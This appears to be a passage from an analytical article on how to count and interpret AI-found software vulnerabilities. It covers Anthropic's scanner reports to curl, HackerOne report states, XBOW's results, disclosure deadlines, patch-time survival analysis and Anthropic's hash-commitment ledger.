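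Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. Others in the industry thought the result reflected curl's strong security more than the model's limits, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*. Their view has some support, since other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg acknowledged that this had left fewer easy bugs to find. A month later, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in collaboration with OpenAI and reported 22 issues. Curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg (2026) wrote *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, so such a low yield was not unique to Claude.

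The second batch came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner on 5 November, in an email with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". Each finding had its own report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested patch. Stenberg gave the team's verdicts on his blog, daniel.haxx.se:

| Curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 5 | 11% |
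| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability that it warned about.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91 percent) pointed to something that needed fixing, and 11 percent were vulnerabilities. Anthropic could accurately quote the first percentage, and a critic the second. But the email's subject line was wrong by curl's standards, because it counted all 45 as vulnerabilities.

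Stenberg compared the batch with the other vulnerability reports curl had received in 2026. The share the team accepted was below average, but the share of ordinary bugs was far above the usual 43 percent or so. He concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He also said that they were too long and that most of the suggested patches still needed human work. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had ever run into them. He may reconsider curl's participation if the findings stay this trivial. Two weeks before the batch arrived, Stenberg (2026) had argued in *ignore the slop* that people should not dismiss AI-assisted reports as slop, because they are "typically accurate and correct".

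An earlier count by VulnCheck, on 9 November, found 34 reports from the same batch on curl's public tracker. Curl's team had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, and not yet assessed nine. Nine days later, Stenberg reported that the team had confirmed five of 45. Either the team changed its mind about one, or VulnCheck counted a report from somebody else.

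### Curl's higher threshold

Curl had become stricter shortly before the batch arrived, which probably lowered the 11 percent. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the maintainers were overloaded and that many new reports depended on odd combinations of options that no real application was likely to use. The team had discussed dismissing every low-severity report but decided against it because the CVE system has an appeals process, so if curl refused a CVE for a true vulnerability, someone else would issue one. Stenberg decided instead to decline more reports on the grounds that the flaw doesn't hurt any actual user.

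A reporter had already appealed one refusal of this kind. The reporter had found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address starting with a dot. Such addresses are illegal in the internet's naming system, so an attacker would generally need access to the victim's machine to make one work. The curl project fixed the bug in December 2025 but considered the risk "lower than LOW" and did not issue a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes, and in June 2026 MITRE sided with the project. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) defends the refusal on the grounds that curl has around thirty billion installations, so each new CVE creates update work for security teams all over the world.

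This bug was real and curl fixed it, but two assessors agreed that it was not a vulnerability. It would be included in a count of fixes but not in a count of CVEs.

If curl's team had applied its older threshold in November, it might have accepted some of the 36 ordinary bugs as low-severity vulnerabilities. Each one would have raised the share of vulnerabilities by 2.2 percentage points, while the share of real problems would have stayed at 91 percent. The share of real problems is therefore better for comparing a model's accuracy over time, at least for projects that change their policies, though the share of vulnerabilities is closer to what curl's users care about.

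### What Anthropic counts as a true positive

Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2 percent is based on the outside firms' verdicts. Besides new vulnerabilities, it counts two kinds of real bug that a maintainer might not want reported. Duplicates are bugs that somebody has already reported, and "won't fix" findings are bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to address, for instance because they are outside the project's threat model or in code that attackers can't normally reach.

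Anthropic says it relies on the firms to determine how many bugs are real, and learns whether a maintainer plans to fix a bug only after the maintainer has assessed the report. It also says that the firms may have made mistakes, and that the number of true positives "should only be taken as one proxy for impact". It calls the number of patches a more reliable proxy, though a slow one.

This is a good reason to use the firms' verdicts when no others exist, as with most confirmed findings, which have not reached a maintainer. It is a weaker reason when a maintainer has replied. Anthropic counts 3,635 findings with replies and could publish a second rate based on the maintainers' decisions.

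The wording also leaves some doubt about what the firms confirm. The dashboard describes a true positive as "a real vulnerability", but its next sentence includes "real bugs". Anthropic's glossary has only "confirmed as real". The broader meaning seems more likely, because the dashboard describes the firms' task as deciding whether each issue is "a real bug" and then how severe it is. By that standard, 91 percent of curl's November batch would be true positives, close to the 94.2 percent that Anthropic reports for the whole scan. A reader who assumed the narrower meaning would expect curl to have accepted about 42 of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities, but it accepted five.

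Curl's result doesn't imply that only 11 percent of the scan's confirmed findings are vulnerabilities. Claude had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, whereas the firms mostly review findings it rates high or critical. Curl is also unusually well tested, and its team is unusually strict.

### Did the rate rise when it should have fallen?

In its November post, VulnCheck called it odd that the true positive rate had risen from 90.8 to 94.2 percent while the ledger's duplicates and withdrawals outnumbered its fixes. By then the ledger had 2,073 duplicate or withdrawn entries (1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals) and only 217 marked as fixed. The dashboard counted more patched findings, 629, but that is still far below 2,073. VulnCheck suspected that the rate was never updated to reflect these later outcomes.

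The comparison with fixes is not a good test of the rate, because a finding without a fix may be false, but it may also be waiting for a patch or for Anthropic to report it. Duplicates can't show that the rate is too high either, because two reports of a real bug are both correct. Many of the duplicates may not even be counted in the rate, since it covers only findings that a firm reviewed, while the ledger also includes findings that went directly to maintainers.

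A worst case shows how much these entries could matter. Suppose that firms had confirmed every duplicate and every withdrawn finding, that all of them are still in Anthropic's totals, and that every withdrawn finding was in fact a false alarm:

| Treatment | Confirmed | Reviewed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6,009 | 6,376 | 94.2% |
| Without the 1,654 duplicates | 4,355 | 4,722 | 92.2% |
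| Also counting the 419 withdrawn findings as false | 3,936 | 4,722 | 83.4% |

The real effect must be smaller, since some withdrawn entries are edited findings that are still valid. Duplicates and withdrawals could therefore lower the rate somewhat, but not enough to make a high rate low.

VulnCheck was right about the missing feedback. A bug that a maintainer declines to fix still counts as a true positive under Anthropic's definition, so the true-positive rate can rise even while maintainers find the reports less useful. Anthropic also has not explained why the number of confirmed findings grew by more than the number of reviewed findings between August and November.

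VulnCheck also cited curl's rejection of 19 findings as a reason to question the rate. That batch went straight to the maintainers three days after the November dashboard, so it is not among the 6,376 reviewed findings. Curl had also rejected the 19 only as vulnerabilities. After assessing all 45, the team had rejected 40 as vulnerabilities, but 36 of those were real bugs. The case is good evidence that "true positive" is a misleading name for what Anthropic measures, but it doesn't show that the firms confirm bugs that don't exist.

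### The states of a bug bounty report

Companies dealt with this problem long before AI models began reporting vulnerabilities. In a bug bounty programme, an organisation invites outsiders to look for flaws in its software and pays for valid reports. Many organisations run their programmes through HackerOne, a platform that records what happens to each report. HackerOne also hosts vulnerability disclosure programmes, which typically accept reports without paying for them.

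Each report on HackerOne has a state, and the state affects the reporter's reputation score, which starts at 100. The main ones are:

| State | Meaning | Effect on reputation |
|---|---|---|
| New | Nobody has read the report | None yet |
| Needs more info | The recipient can't reproduce the flaw or see its impact | None |
| Triaged | The recipient has evaluated the report but not yet fixed the flaw | +7 |
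| Resolved | The recipient has fixed the flaw | Keeps the +7 |
| Duplicate | Somebody has already reported it | From +2 to −5 |
| Informative | The report may be accurate, but the recipient sees no need to act | 0 |
| Not applicable | The recipient considers the report invalid | −5 |
| Spam | The report is junk | −10 |

Under HackerOne's scoring rules, a reporter can earn two points for a duplicate of a resolved report but loses five for a duplicate of a "not applicable" report. The "duplicate" state therefore covers both real flaws and false alarms.

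The status "triaged" is provisional. HackerOne's *Report States* notes that a triaged bug may in rare cases become a duplicate or informative after further review. HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side* explains that in the programmes HackerOne manages for its customers, the platform's own analysts validate each report and remove the duplicate, informative and inapplicable ones before the customer's team gets the rest.

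The scoring also gives reporters a reason to argue about labels. When curl ran a bounty on the platform, some reporters whose findings it had closed as "not applicable" insisted that the right label was "informative", which carries no penalty, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* (daniel.haxx.se, 2024). Reporters can also avoid losing points by closing a report themselves before the recipient triages it. Whether a report is labeled informative or not applicable may therefore reflect some bargaining as well as the report's quality.

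### XBOW's submissions

In 2025 XBOW, an AI system made by a company of the same name, reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. It tested live websites without access to their source code. Automated checks called validators confirmed each finding, for instance by opening a page in a browser to see whether the attacker's script ran. XBOW's staff then reviewed the findings before submission, as HackerOne's rules required.

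XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says the system submitted nearly 1,060 vulnerabilities and gives the state of almost all of them:

| State | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% |
| Triaged | 303 | 29% |
| New | 33 | 3% |
| Pending review | 125 | 12% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 20% |
| Informative | 209 | 20% |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% |
| Total | 1,044 | |

The same article says that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real security issue. But the table shows that programme owners had accepted at most 433 submissions (the resolved and triaged ones), while 158 were awaiting a decision and 245 were informative or not applicable. The article also refers to "thousands of validated vulnerabilities", which is more than XBOW says it submitted, so that total presumably relies on the company's own validators.

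XBOW deserves credit for publishing figures that let readers check its claims. They also let readers calculate a success rate in several ways. Leaving out the 158 undecided submissions gives 886 with an outcome:

| What counts as a success | Successes | Share of 886 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 15% |
| Resolved or triaged | 433 | 49% |
| Resolved, triaged or duplicate | 641 | 72% |
| Anything except not applicable | 850 | 96% |

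Under Anthropic's definition of a true positive, which includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, XBOW's rate would be between 72 and 96 percent, depending on how many of the reports marked "informative" described real flaws. A fair number probably did, since XBOW says that many came from programmes that exclude certain kinds of flaw, such as those in other companies' software. But some of the duplicates may have repeated invalid reports.

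Even the 96 percent figure needs careful interpretation, because XBOW says its own staff closed most of the 36 reports marked not applicable. A recipient might have classified some of those as informative, or some of the informative ones as not applicable.

The article's severity figures have a similar problem. Programme owners had classified 54 submissions from the previous 90 days as critical, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low. That is 885 submissions, more than twice the 433 that owners had accepted in total. The severity figures must therefore include hundreds of reports that no owner had accepted, so the 296 rated critical or high may not all be confirmed vulnerabilities.

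TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard* lists the 36 inapplicable reports as "considered applicable", which presents the clearest failures as successes. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives yet another total, 285 reported vulnerabilities. It also quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW, who said there were "good reasons not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". He recommended checks that don't rely on AI, although XBOW's own article says some of the company's validators use a language model.

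### Validity rates on HackerOne and at curl

XBOW's share of valid submissions appears higher than HackerOne's average, but the two figures may not be comparable. Rice's *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* reports that HackerOne received a record 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76 percent more than a year earlier, and that about 25 percent were valid. If "valid" means triaged or resolved, XBOW's share was 41 percent of all its submissions. However, XBOW says that most of its triaged reports went to disclosure programmes that acknowledged the issue but did not fix it. HackerOne (2026) also described the same 25 percent as "confirmed exploitable" when it announced a new validation product, which sounds stricter than "triaged".

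Rice emphasises that the share of valid reports held steady as submissions grew. At that rate, valid reports in March rose by about 5,000 over the year, to roughly 11,700. Invalid reports, which people also had to read, rose by about 15,000, to roughly 35,000. The software company Elastic receives 600 to 850 bounty reports a year and estimates that a typical one takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes, or 300 to 850 hours a year in total. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports that end up marked "informative" or "not applicable".

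Curl's records show how a validity rate can change for reasons unrelated to the number of real flaws. The project ran its bounty from April 2019 to January 2026 and paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. The table compares its results with those for later reports:

| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
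| Bounty, April 2019 to October 2024 (477 reports) | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| Bounty, 2025 | Under 5% | Not published | Not published |
| 2026, before the OSS Scanner batch | Above 11% | About 43% | Under 46% |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 (45 findings) | 11% | 80% | 9% |

(The 46 percent is what remains after subtracting the other two shares.)

The confirmation rate fell by two thirds in 2025, but curl received nearly as many reports of real vulnerabilities a month as before. It confirmed 73 vulnerabilities in the first five and a half years, or about 1.1 a month. It confirmed 14 more in the next 15 months or so, about 0.9 a month, bringing the total to 87 when daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* announced the closure. The confirmation rate fell mainly because the team received many more bad reports, a large number of them written by AI. Stenberg suspected that the money attracted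 bad reports and ended the bounty to remove the incentive.

The quality of reports then improved sharply from about March 2026. Curl had stopped paying at the end of January and AI models were getting better at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. By early summer, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025.

Publishing the full set of outcomes shows differences that the share of vulnerabilities alone leaves out. OSS Scanner's share was slightly lower than the old bounty's, at 11 percent against 15, but two thirds of the bounty reports described no bug at all, compared with one in eleven of the scanner's findings. Stenberg wrote in 2024 that the team could dismiss most of the worthless reports within minutes, while a long and plausible one took much more time to disprove. Fixing an ordinary bug also takes time, but it improves curl.

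### What labs can borrow

AI labs could adopt HackerOne's practice of giving every report exactly one state from a fixed list. The counts for each state would then add up to the total number of reports, and undecided reports would be counted separately. Anthropic's "acknowledged" row combines every kind of reply, so it provides neither a full breakdown nor a count of undecided findings. If Anthropic divided its 3,635 acknowledged findings into accepted vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs, duplicates, "won't fix" findings, false alarms and findings awaiting a decision, readers could calculate whichever rate they needed.

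The recipient should choose the state, because the recipient knows the threat model and bears the consequences. On curl's public tracker, each suspected vulnerability begins with the label ASSESS, which the maintainers later replace with NONE, LOW or MEDIUM. (More serious flaws stay private.) Anyone may object, and the team will reconsider if the argument is convincing (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). But the NONE label is too broad for a lab to use. On curl's tracker it covers all 40 findings that the team did not accept, and readers need Stenberg's post to learn that 36 of them were real bugs.

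Most maintainers have to make these decisions anyway, and the curl project's policy is already to explain every rejected report. A lab could collect the verdicts itself from replies and public trackers, as VulnCheck did for curl, without giving overworked maintainers another form to fill in. Where a maintainer has not given a clear verdict, the lab should leave the finding undecided instead of guessing.

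Bug bounties also attract people who submit reports on the chance of being paid, so a 25 percent validity rate on HackerOne is a poor standard for a lab that chooses what to report and earns no bounty for it. Beating that rate would not show that the lab's model is better than skilled human researchers.

Scope rules are another problem, because they exclude some real flaws from rewards. Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic's bounty doesn't pay for denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable. Yet the OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic's researchers considered critical was of this kind. A company has good reasons not to invite strangers to take down its live services, but a bounty with such rules can reject a report without anyone having decided that the flaw is false or harmless. A lab that borrows the triage states should therefore record "out of scope" separately.

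The same rules show how much a recipient's incentives matter. Anthropic requires outsiders to validate every vulnerability and supply a working demonstration, and it may close unproven AI-written reports as "not applicable". It pays only for the first report of a flaw, and pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. These terms are reasonable for a company that has to read and pay for the reports, but they are stricter than the definition of success Anthropic uses for its own reports to others, which includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings.

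Open-source maintainers don't save any bounty money by rejecting a lab's report, but they avoid the work of a CVE, and curl has openly responded to that pressure with its new threshold. Maintainers' verdicts can therefore be too harsh, just as verdicts from firms that a lab has hired can be too generous. Where both exist, a lab should publish them side by side. Readers could then see which findings a firm confirmed but a maintainer called ordinary bugs, and how often this happens.

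## Disclosure, patches and real-world effect

Even when a hired firm and a maintainer agree that a finding is a real vulnerability, users are no safer until the maintainer fixes it and they install the fix. Different people can count what happens at each stage after a lab writes its report:

| Stage | What has happened | Who can count it | Count in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | The lab sent a report to the maintainer | The lab | 5,087 |
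| Acknowledged | The maintainer replied | The lab and the maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | The maintainer changed the code to remove the flaw | Anyone who can read the code and knows what to look for | 629 |
| Advisory | A CVE authority or GitHub issued an identifier | The issuer, and the public once the record is out | 733 identifiers |
| Installed | Users run the corrected version | Whoever operates the software | No figure |
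| Exploited | Attackers used the flaw | Victims, and companies that watch for attacks | 2 of 442 CVEs, according to VulnCheck |
| Harm prevented | An attack that would have succeeded did not | Nobody directly | No figure |

A lab knows how many reports it sent and how many replies it got. It has to search for patches, and it can rarely tell who installed them. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that its patch count "does not guarantee that those patches have been widely installed". After wolfSSL's maintainers fix a flaw, for example, each manufacturer that uses the library has to add the new version to its product, and each owner has to install the update.

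"Patched" also has two meanings on Anthropic's site. The dashboard's text refers to fixes that maintainers have "created and released", while the glossary requires only that "a patch has landed after the report was sent". Programmers usually say a patch has landed when it enters the project's code, which can be weeks before the next release. Neither definition requires that the report led to the patch, and somebody else may have reported the same bug.

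### Direct disclosure since May

The 5,087 "vulnerabilities" that Anthropic says it has disclosed include 3,225 reports that went to maintainers without independent review. The dashboard's description of these reports has changed since the May version:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label in the chart | "Reported direct to maintainers by Anthropic, at their request" | "Reported direct to maintainers by Anthropic" |
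| Explanation | "This happens when maintainers specifically request" them | "This also happens when maintainers specifically request" them |
| Direct reports | 1,129 of 1,596 (71%) | 3,225 of 5,087 (63%) |

The word "also" implies that some direct reports went to maintainers who had not asked for them, but the dashboard doesn't describe those cases. OSS Scanner may be an innocent explanation. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, projects that enrol get reports as soon as the scan is done, with no human review, so their maintainers have consented even if they never made a separate request. The distinction matters because a maintainer who asks for raw findings has agreed to check them, unlike one who gets them unasked.

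Anthropic's written policy doesn't yet match this practice. Anthropic states there that every report "generally reflects" a finding that a human researcher has reviewed and confirmed, but reports without independent review have been the majority since at least May. Anthropic called these reports "unvetted bugs" in its May update.

Most of the 3,225 reports probably describe real bugs. About 190 would be false alarms if they were wrong as often as the findings that firms reviewed, or closer to 290 if they were wrong as often as OSS Scanner's November batch at curl. But the curl team decided that most of that batch were not vulnerabilities, so the word "vulnerabilities" in Anthropic's headline is harder to defend than the number. An accurate headline would be: "Anthropic sent maintainers 5,087 reports, 1,862 of which outside firms had confirmed beforehand."

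### Where the delay comes from

Some of the delay comes before a maintainer receives a report. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidates at its pace up to then. Between May and November, Anthropic averaged about 21 reports a day, and at that rate the 32,879 candidates still unreported would take more than four years. Many of them will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms, so the real backlog is smaller. But other people can find the same bugs in the meantime. Garrity describes an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it.

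Maintainers then need time to write a fix. Many are volunteers, and Anthropic acknowledged in May that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. By contrast, it said, customers of its Claude Security product had used a model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because companies can fix their own code without coordinating with anyone. That comparison is plausible, but Anthropic didn't say how many vulnerabilities those customers had found, so readers can't calculate what share they fixed.

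Publication comes later still. Anthropic's policy sets several deadlines, and all but one will change for reports it sends from 1 January 2027:

| Deadline | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Contacting an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
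| Publishing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update and for flaws in a technical standard, which nobody can fix by changing one program.

The new deadlines will distort any count of published flaws. A serious flaw that Anthropic reports on 31 December 2026 has a default deadline of 31 March 2027, but one it reports a day later has a default deadline of 31 January. Published findings could therefore surge early in 2027 even if Claude finds bugs at the same rate. The same may happen at Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for vulnerabilities in widely used software. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*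 that the team will move to a 60-day deadline in February 2027 and a 30-day deadline in January 2028.

The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed. Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow, as Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

Anthropic has also missed deadlines under its existing policy. In June, Garrity counted ten unpublished findings that were more than 90 days old, and another 168 that were due to pass 90 days within a month. In November, Anthropic confirmed that some high and critical reports were overdue, without saying how many, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Part of the lag in the public record is therefore Anthropic's choice, though there can be good reasons to wait, since publishing an unpatched flaw tells attackers about it.

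A maintainer may fix a flaw in an ordinary update without publishing an advisory, which is known as a silent fix. Users then have no particular reason to install that update quickly. Anthropic finds silent fixes by having Claude scan the projects, but says it is probably missing some.

In May the number of silent fixes was small, but the exact number is unclear. The dashboard showed 97 patched findings, 88 of them with an advisory, which leaves nine without one. Anthropic's update of the same day listed 75 patched findings rated high or critical, 65 of them with a public advisory, which leaves ten. These counts conflict, because the high and critical findings are a subset of all findings. Perhaps one identifier existed but was not yet public, so only the dashboard counted it.

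### Patch rates and the two-week average

Maintainers had patched 629 of the findings Anthropic had reported to them, or 12.4 percent. The patches are 1.7 percent of all 37,966 candidates, but that rate makes patching look far less successful than it has been, because Anthropic had not told maintainers about 87 percent of the candidates.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, avoided this problem with the May figures by giving both rates. In November, VulnCheck instead compared the 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger with all 37,966 candidates and called the result "a staggering failure". Poireault reported the share of candidates fixed as less than 0.5 percent, but it is nearly 0.6 percent.

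Dividing the number of fixes by the number of all candidates shows how much of the model's output has led to a fix so far. The share is very small, which is useful information for anyone who expected tens of thousands of repaired flaws. But it depends on the model, the hired firms, Anthropic's reporting and the maintainers, so it can't show which of them is slow.

Even 12.4 percent understates the share of reports that will eventually lead to a patch, because some of the 5,087 reports were only days old. If Anthropic sent 2,000 more reports tomorrow, the rate would fall however fast the maintainers worked.

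The most quoted figure for patching speed leaves out slow fixes that hadn't happened yet when it was calculated. Anthropic wrote in May that a high or critical bug takes two weeks to patch on average, but such an average can only include bugs that already have a patch. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had reported, so the other 455 had no patching time to include. A bug reported on 1 May, for example, could count towards the average on 22 May only if its maintainer had fixed it within three weeks.

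If maintainers later fixed each of the other 455 bugs exactly 90 days after the report, the average time from report to fix would be 79 days instead of 14.

### Following each month's reports

Medical researchers often need to know how long patients survive after a treatment when many of them are still alive at the end of the study. Leaving those patients out, or counting them as having died on the last day, would make survival look too short. Survival analysis, the set of methods for this problem, uses each patient's data for as long as researchers followed them and treats what happened afterwards as unknown. Statisticians call these incomplete records "censored".

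A lab can treat reports the same way, with the patch in place of the death. The simplest version is a table that groups reports by the month in which the lab sent them and follows each group. Here is an invented one for 2 November:

| Reports sent in | Reports | Patched within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 (25%) | 160 (40%) |
| July | 600 | 60 (10%) | 150 (25%) | Too early |
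| September | 1,500 | 150 (10%) | Too early | Too early |

Maintainers in this example work at the same speed throughout. Adding up the latest figure in each row gives 460 patches for 2,500 reports, or 18 percent, because most of the reports are from September. A reader who saw only that total would not know that 40 percent of April's reports had led to a patch, or that September's were being patched at the same rate.

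The Kaplan–Meier method combines the groups into one estimate. For each period, it takes the reports that were still unpatched at the start and that the lab followed to the end, and calculates the share that stayed unpatched. It then multiplies the shares:

(1 − 250/2,500) × (1 − 150/900) × (1 − 60/300) = 0.60

In the first 30 days, maintainers patched 250 of all 2,500 reports. From day 31 to day 90, only the April and July reports can contribute. They had 900 unpatched findings between them, of which maintainers fixed 150. From day 91 to day 180 only April's remain, with 60 fixes among 300. The estimate is that 60 percent of reports are still unpatched after 180 days. (With exact dates, the lab would repeat the calculation for every day on which somebody released a patch.)

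The estimate holds only if maintainers handle later reports as quickly as earlier ones. They could easily slow down, since they may take longer over each report as they receive more each month. Readers could see a slowdown in the monthly table without waiting half a year, for example if the 30-day share fell from 10 percent in July to 5 percent in September.

Some reports will never lead to a patch, because the maintainer rejects them or decides not to fix the bug. A lab should list these in a separate column, "closed without a fix", and keep the original number of reports as the denominator. Deleting them from the table would raise the patched share, and leaving them unmarked would make them look as if they were still pending.

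The lab should also say whether it counts time from when it discovered a flaw or from when it reported the flaw to maintainers. Counting from the report measures how quickly maintainers respond, while counting from discovery also includes the lab's own delay. The discovery date may matter more to users, since an attacker could find the flaw before the lab reports it. The lab could publish both tables during a disclosure window, because they don't need to name any project.

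### How the ledger works

While a flaw is secret, outsiders can't examine the report. Anthropic's ledger is meant to let them check later that the company didn't change its account in the meantime. It uses a hash function, SHA-3-512, which turns a document of any length into a 128-character string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown document from its string, or to construct two documents with the same string.

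The procedure has four steps:

1. Anthropic writes a document about the finding. It has fields for the project, the version and location of the code, the severity ratings, a technical description, instructions for reproducing the flaw, and a separate hash of the demonstration that triggers it.
2. Anthropic computes the document's hash and lists it in the ledger. This is a commitment, because any later edit to the document, even of one character, would produce a different hash.
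3. Once the maintainer has the report, the entry also shows its status, the severity ratings and the discovery date. The project and the kind of bug stay hidden.
4. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the document. Anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

The document must follow a strict layout, with sorted fields and no spaces between them, so that everyone who hashes the same information gets the same result.

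A matching hash proves that the published text is the text Anthropic committed to. For example, Anthropic can't quietly change Claude's original severity rating from "critical" to "medium" after the maintainer disagrees. But the match doesn't show that the bug is real or important, or that Claude found it, because a false report can be hashed too.

The ledger's dates are also weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic notes that "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. An outsider can be sure only that the document existed by the time somebody first saw the hash in public, which may be months after the listed date because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches. Garrity found the same problem with the dates on which findings supposedly became public.

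A commitment covers only what is in the document. Anthropic enters "null" in fields that it didn't know or didn't commit, so a reader should check how much the document contained before crediting the lab with an early and detailed discovery.

A dishonest lab could commit to thousands of guesses and reveal only the ones that proved right. Anthropic's rules guard against this by requiring every hash to stay in the ledger, including those of withdrawn and duplicate findings. Outsiders need old copies of the ledger to check that Anthropic follows this rule. Old copies also show when a flaw has appeared under different identifiers. In June, the entry for a serious flaw in the publishing platform Ghost had the identifier ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR. The November dashboard lists the same CVE under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP, perhaps because Anthropic had recorded the flaw twice.

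### 217 fixes or 629

The ledger and the dashboard give very different numbers of fixes, and the gap has existed since the start:

| Date of the count | "Fixed" in the ledger | "Patched" on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| May to early June | 27 | 97 |
| Early September | 202 | 421 |
| 2 November | 217 | 629 |

VulnCheck used the ledger's figures when it wrote that Anthropic had "fixed just 15 more" findings in two months. The dashboard showed an increase of 208. Garrity had pointed out the mismatch in September, so his November post should have mentioned that the ledger might be less complete than the dashboard.

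The two sources give nearly the same number of reports. The ledger has 4,866 entries marked as disclosed and 217 marked as fixed, for a total of 5,083, and the dashboard counts 5,087. The 412 missing fixes are therefore probably among the entries that Anthropic has marked as disclosed but not yet as fixed.

Anthropic does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the ledger shows a finding as fixed only when its details become public, which under the current policy can be up to 45 days after the patch. Coopersmith observed in May that entries didn't name the project until it had fixed the bug.

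But the waiting period can't account for the whole gap. The dashboard listed 421 patched findings by 8 September, and 55 days later the ledger showed only 217. Unless Anthropic had removed many of the 421 from its count or extended the wait for them, about 200 fixes were overdue for publication. That would fit with its admission two weeks later that it had fallen behind on some disclosures.

Garrity also found that in June only 14 of the 27 fixed findings had a CVE in the ledger, though all of them had one elsewhere. In September the separate CVE list had 70 entries and the main ledger 82, while for GitHub advisories the numbers were 49 and 77. He suspected that AI had helped to compile the ledger and that people had not reviewed it properly. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that, but mismatched lists of public identifiers on one website do suggest careless record-keeping. His objection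 that neither list added up to 421 fixes is weaker, because maintainers can fix a bug without an advisory and Anthropic withholds identifiers until the window closes.

The better figure for the number of patches is 629, though outsiders can check only part of it. Silent fixes could make it too low. It could also overstate Anthropic's contribution, since other researchers may have prompted some of the patches. The definition of "patched" excludes fixes made before Anthropic's report, but it would include one that somebody else prompted a day after the report.

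### Few attacks, and two ways to read them

VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by 9 November and knew of attacks using two of them (0.45 percent). Garrity presented this as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated. The 442 were about 0.5 percent of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026. VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities attackers exploit, so it benefits when customers believe that most newly found flaws can wait. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells models and security tools that find flaws.

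Anthropic argued in its defence in May that disclosed vulnerabilities are a "lagging indicator" of what its models can do. The delays make that true of any count of CVEs, but they don't show that the undisclosed findings are as serious as Anthropic believes. The argument also gets weaker as the deadlines pass, because many of the early findings should have been public by November.

A count of credited CVEs also leaves out most of what Anthropic's partners do with the model. The 271 bugs that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview are covered by three CVEs credited to Mozilla's own engineers. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) instead counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations, whoever got the credit. There were around 1,500 in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview.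 By then, Anthropic's partner Palo Alto Networks had shipped a release with over five times its usual number of patches.

The timing suggests that the model contributed to the rise, but other AI tools were improving in the same months, and Epoch AI's count can't separate the model's effect from theirs. VulnCheck's figure of 442 is closer to a minimum for Anthropic's contribution, and the June spike shows how much that figure may leave out.

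There are several possible reasons why only two of the 442 flaws are known to have been exploited. Most may be useless to attackers, for instance because few people use the affected feature. Maintainers may have fixed the flaws, and users installed the fixes, before attackers could act, which was the programme's aim. Attackers may also need more time to exploit flaws that became public only recently. Two is a minimum, because some attacks go unnoticed.

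One of the two, CVE-2026-26980, is the Ghost flaw, which lets anyone read a website's database without logging in. If attackers were using it before Anthropic reported it, they had found it independently, and the report helped stop them. If they began after the fix came out, the publicity may have led them to sites that had not yet updated. Both cases are counted the same way in the number of exploited flaws, so anyone who publishes that number should also give the dates of the first known attack, the report and the patch.

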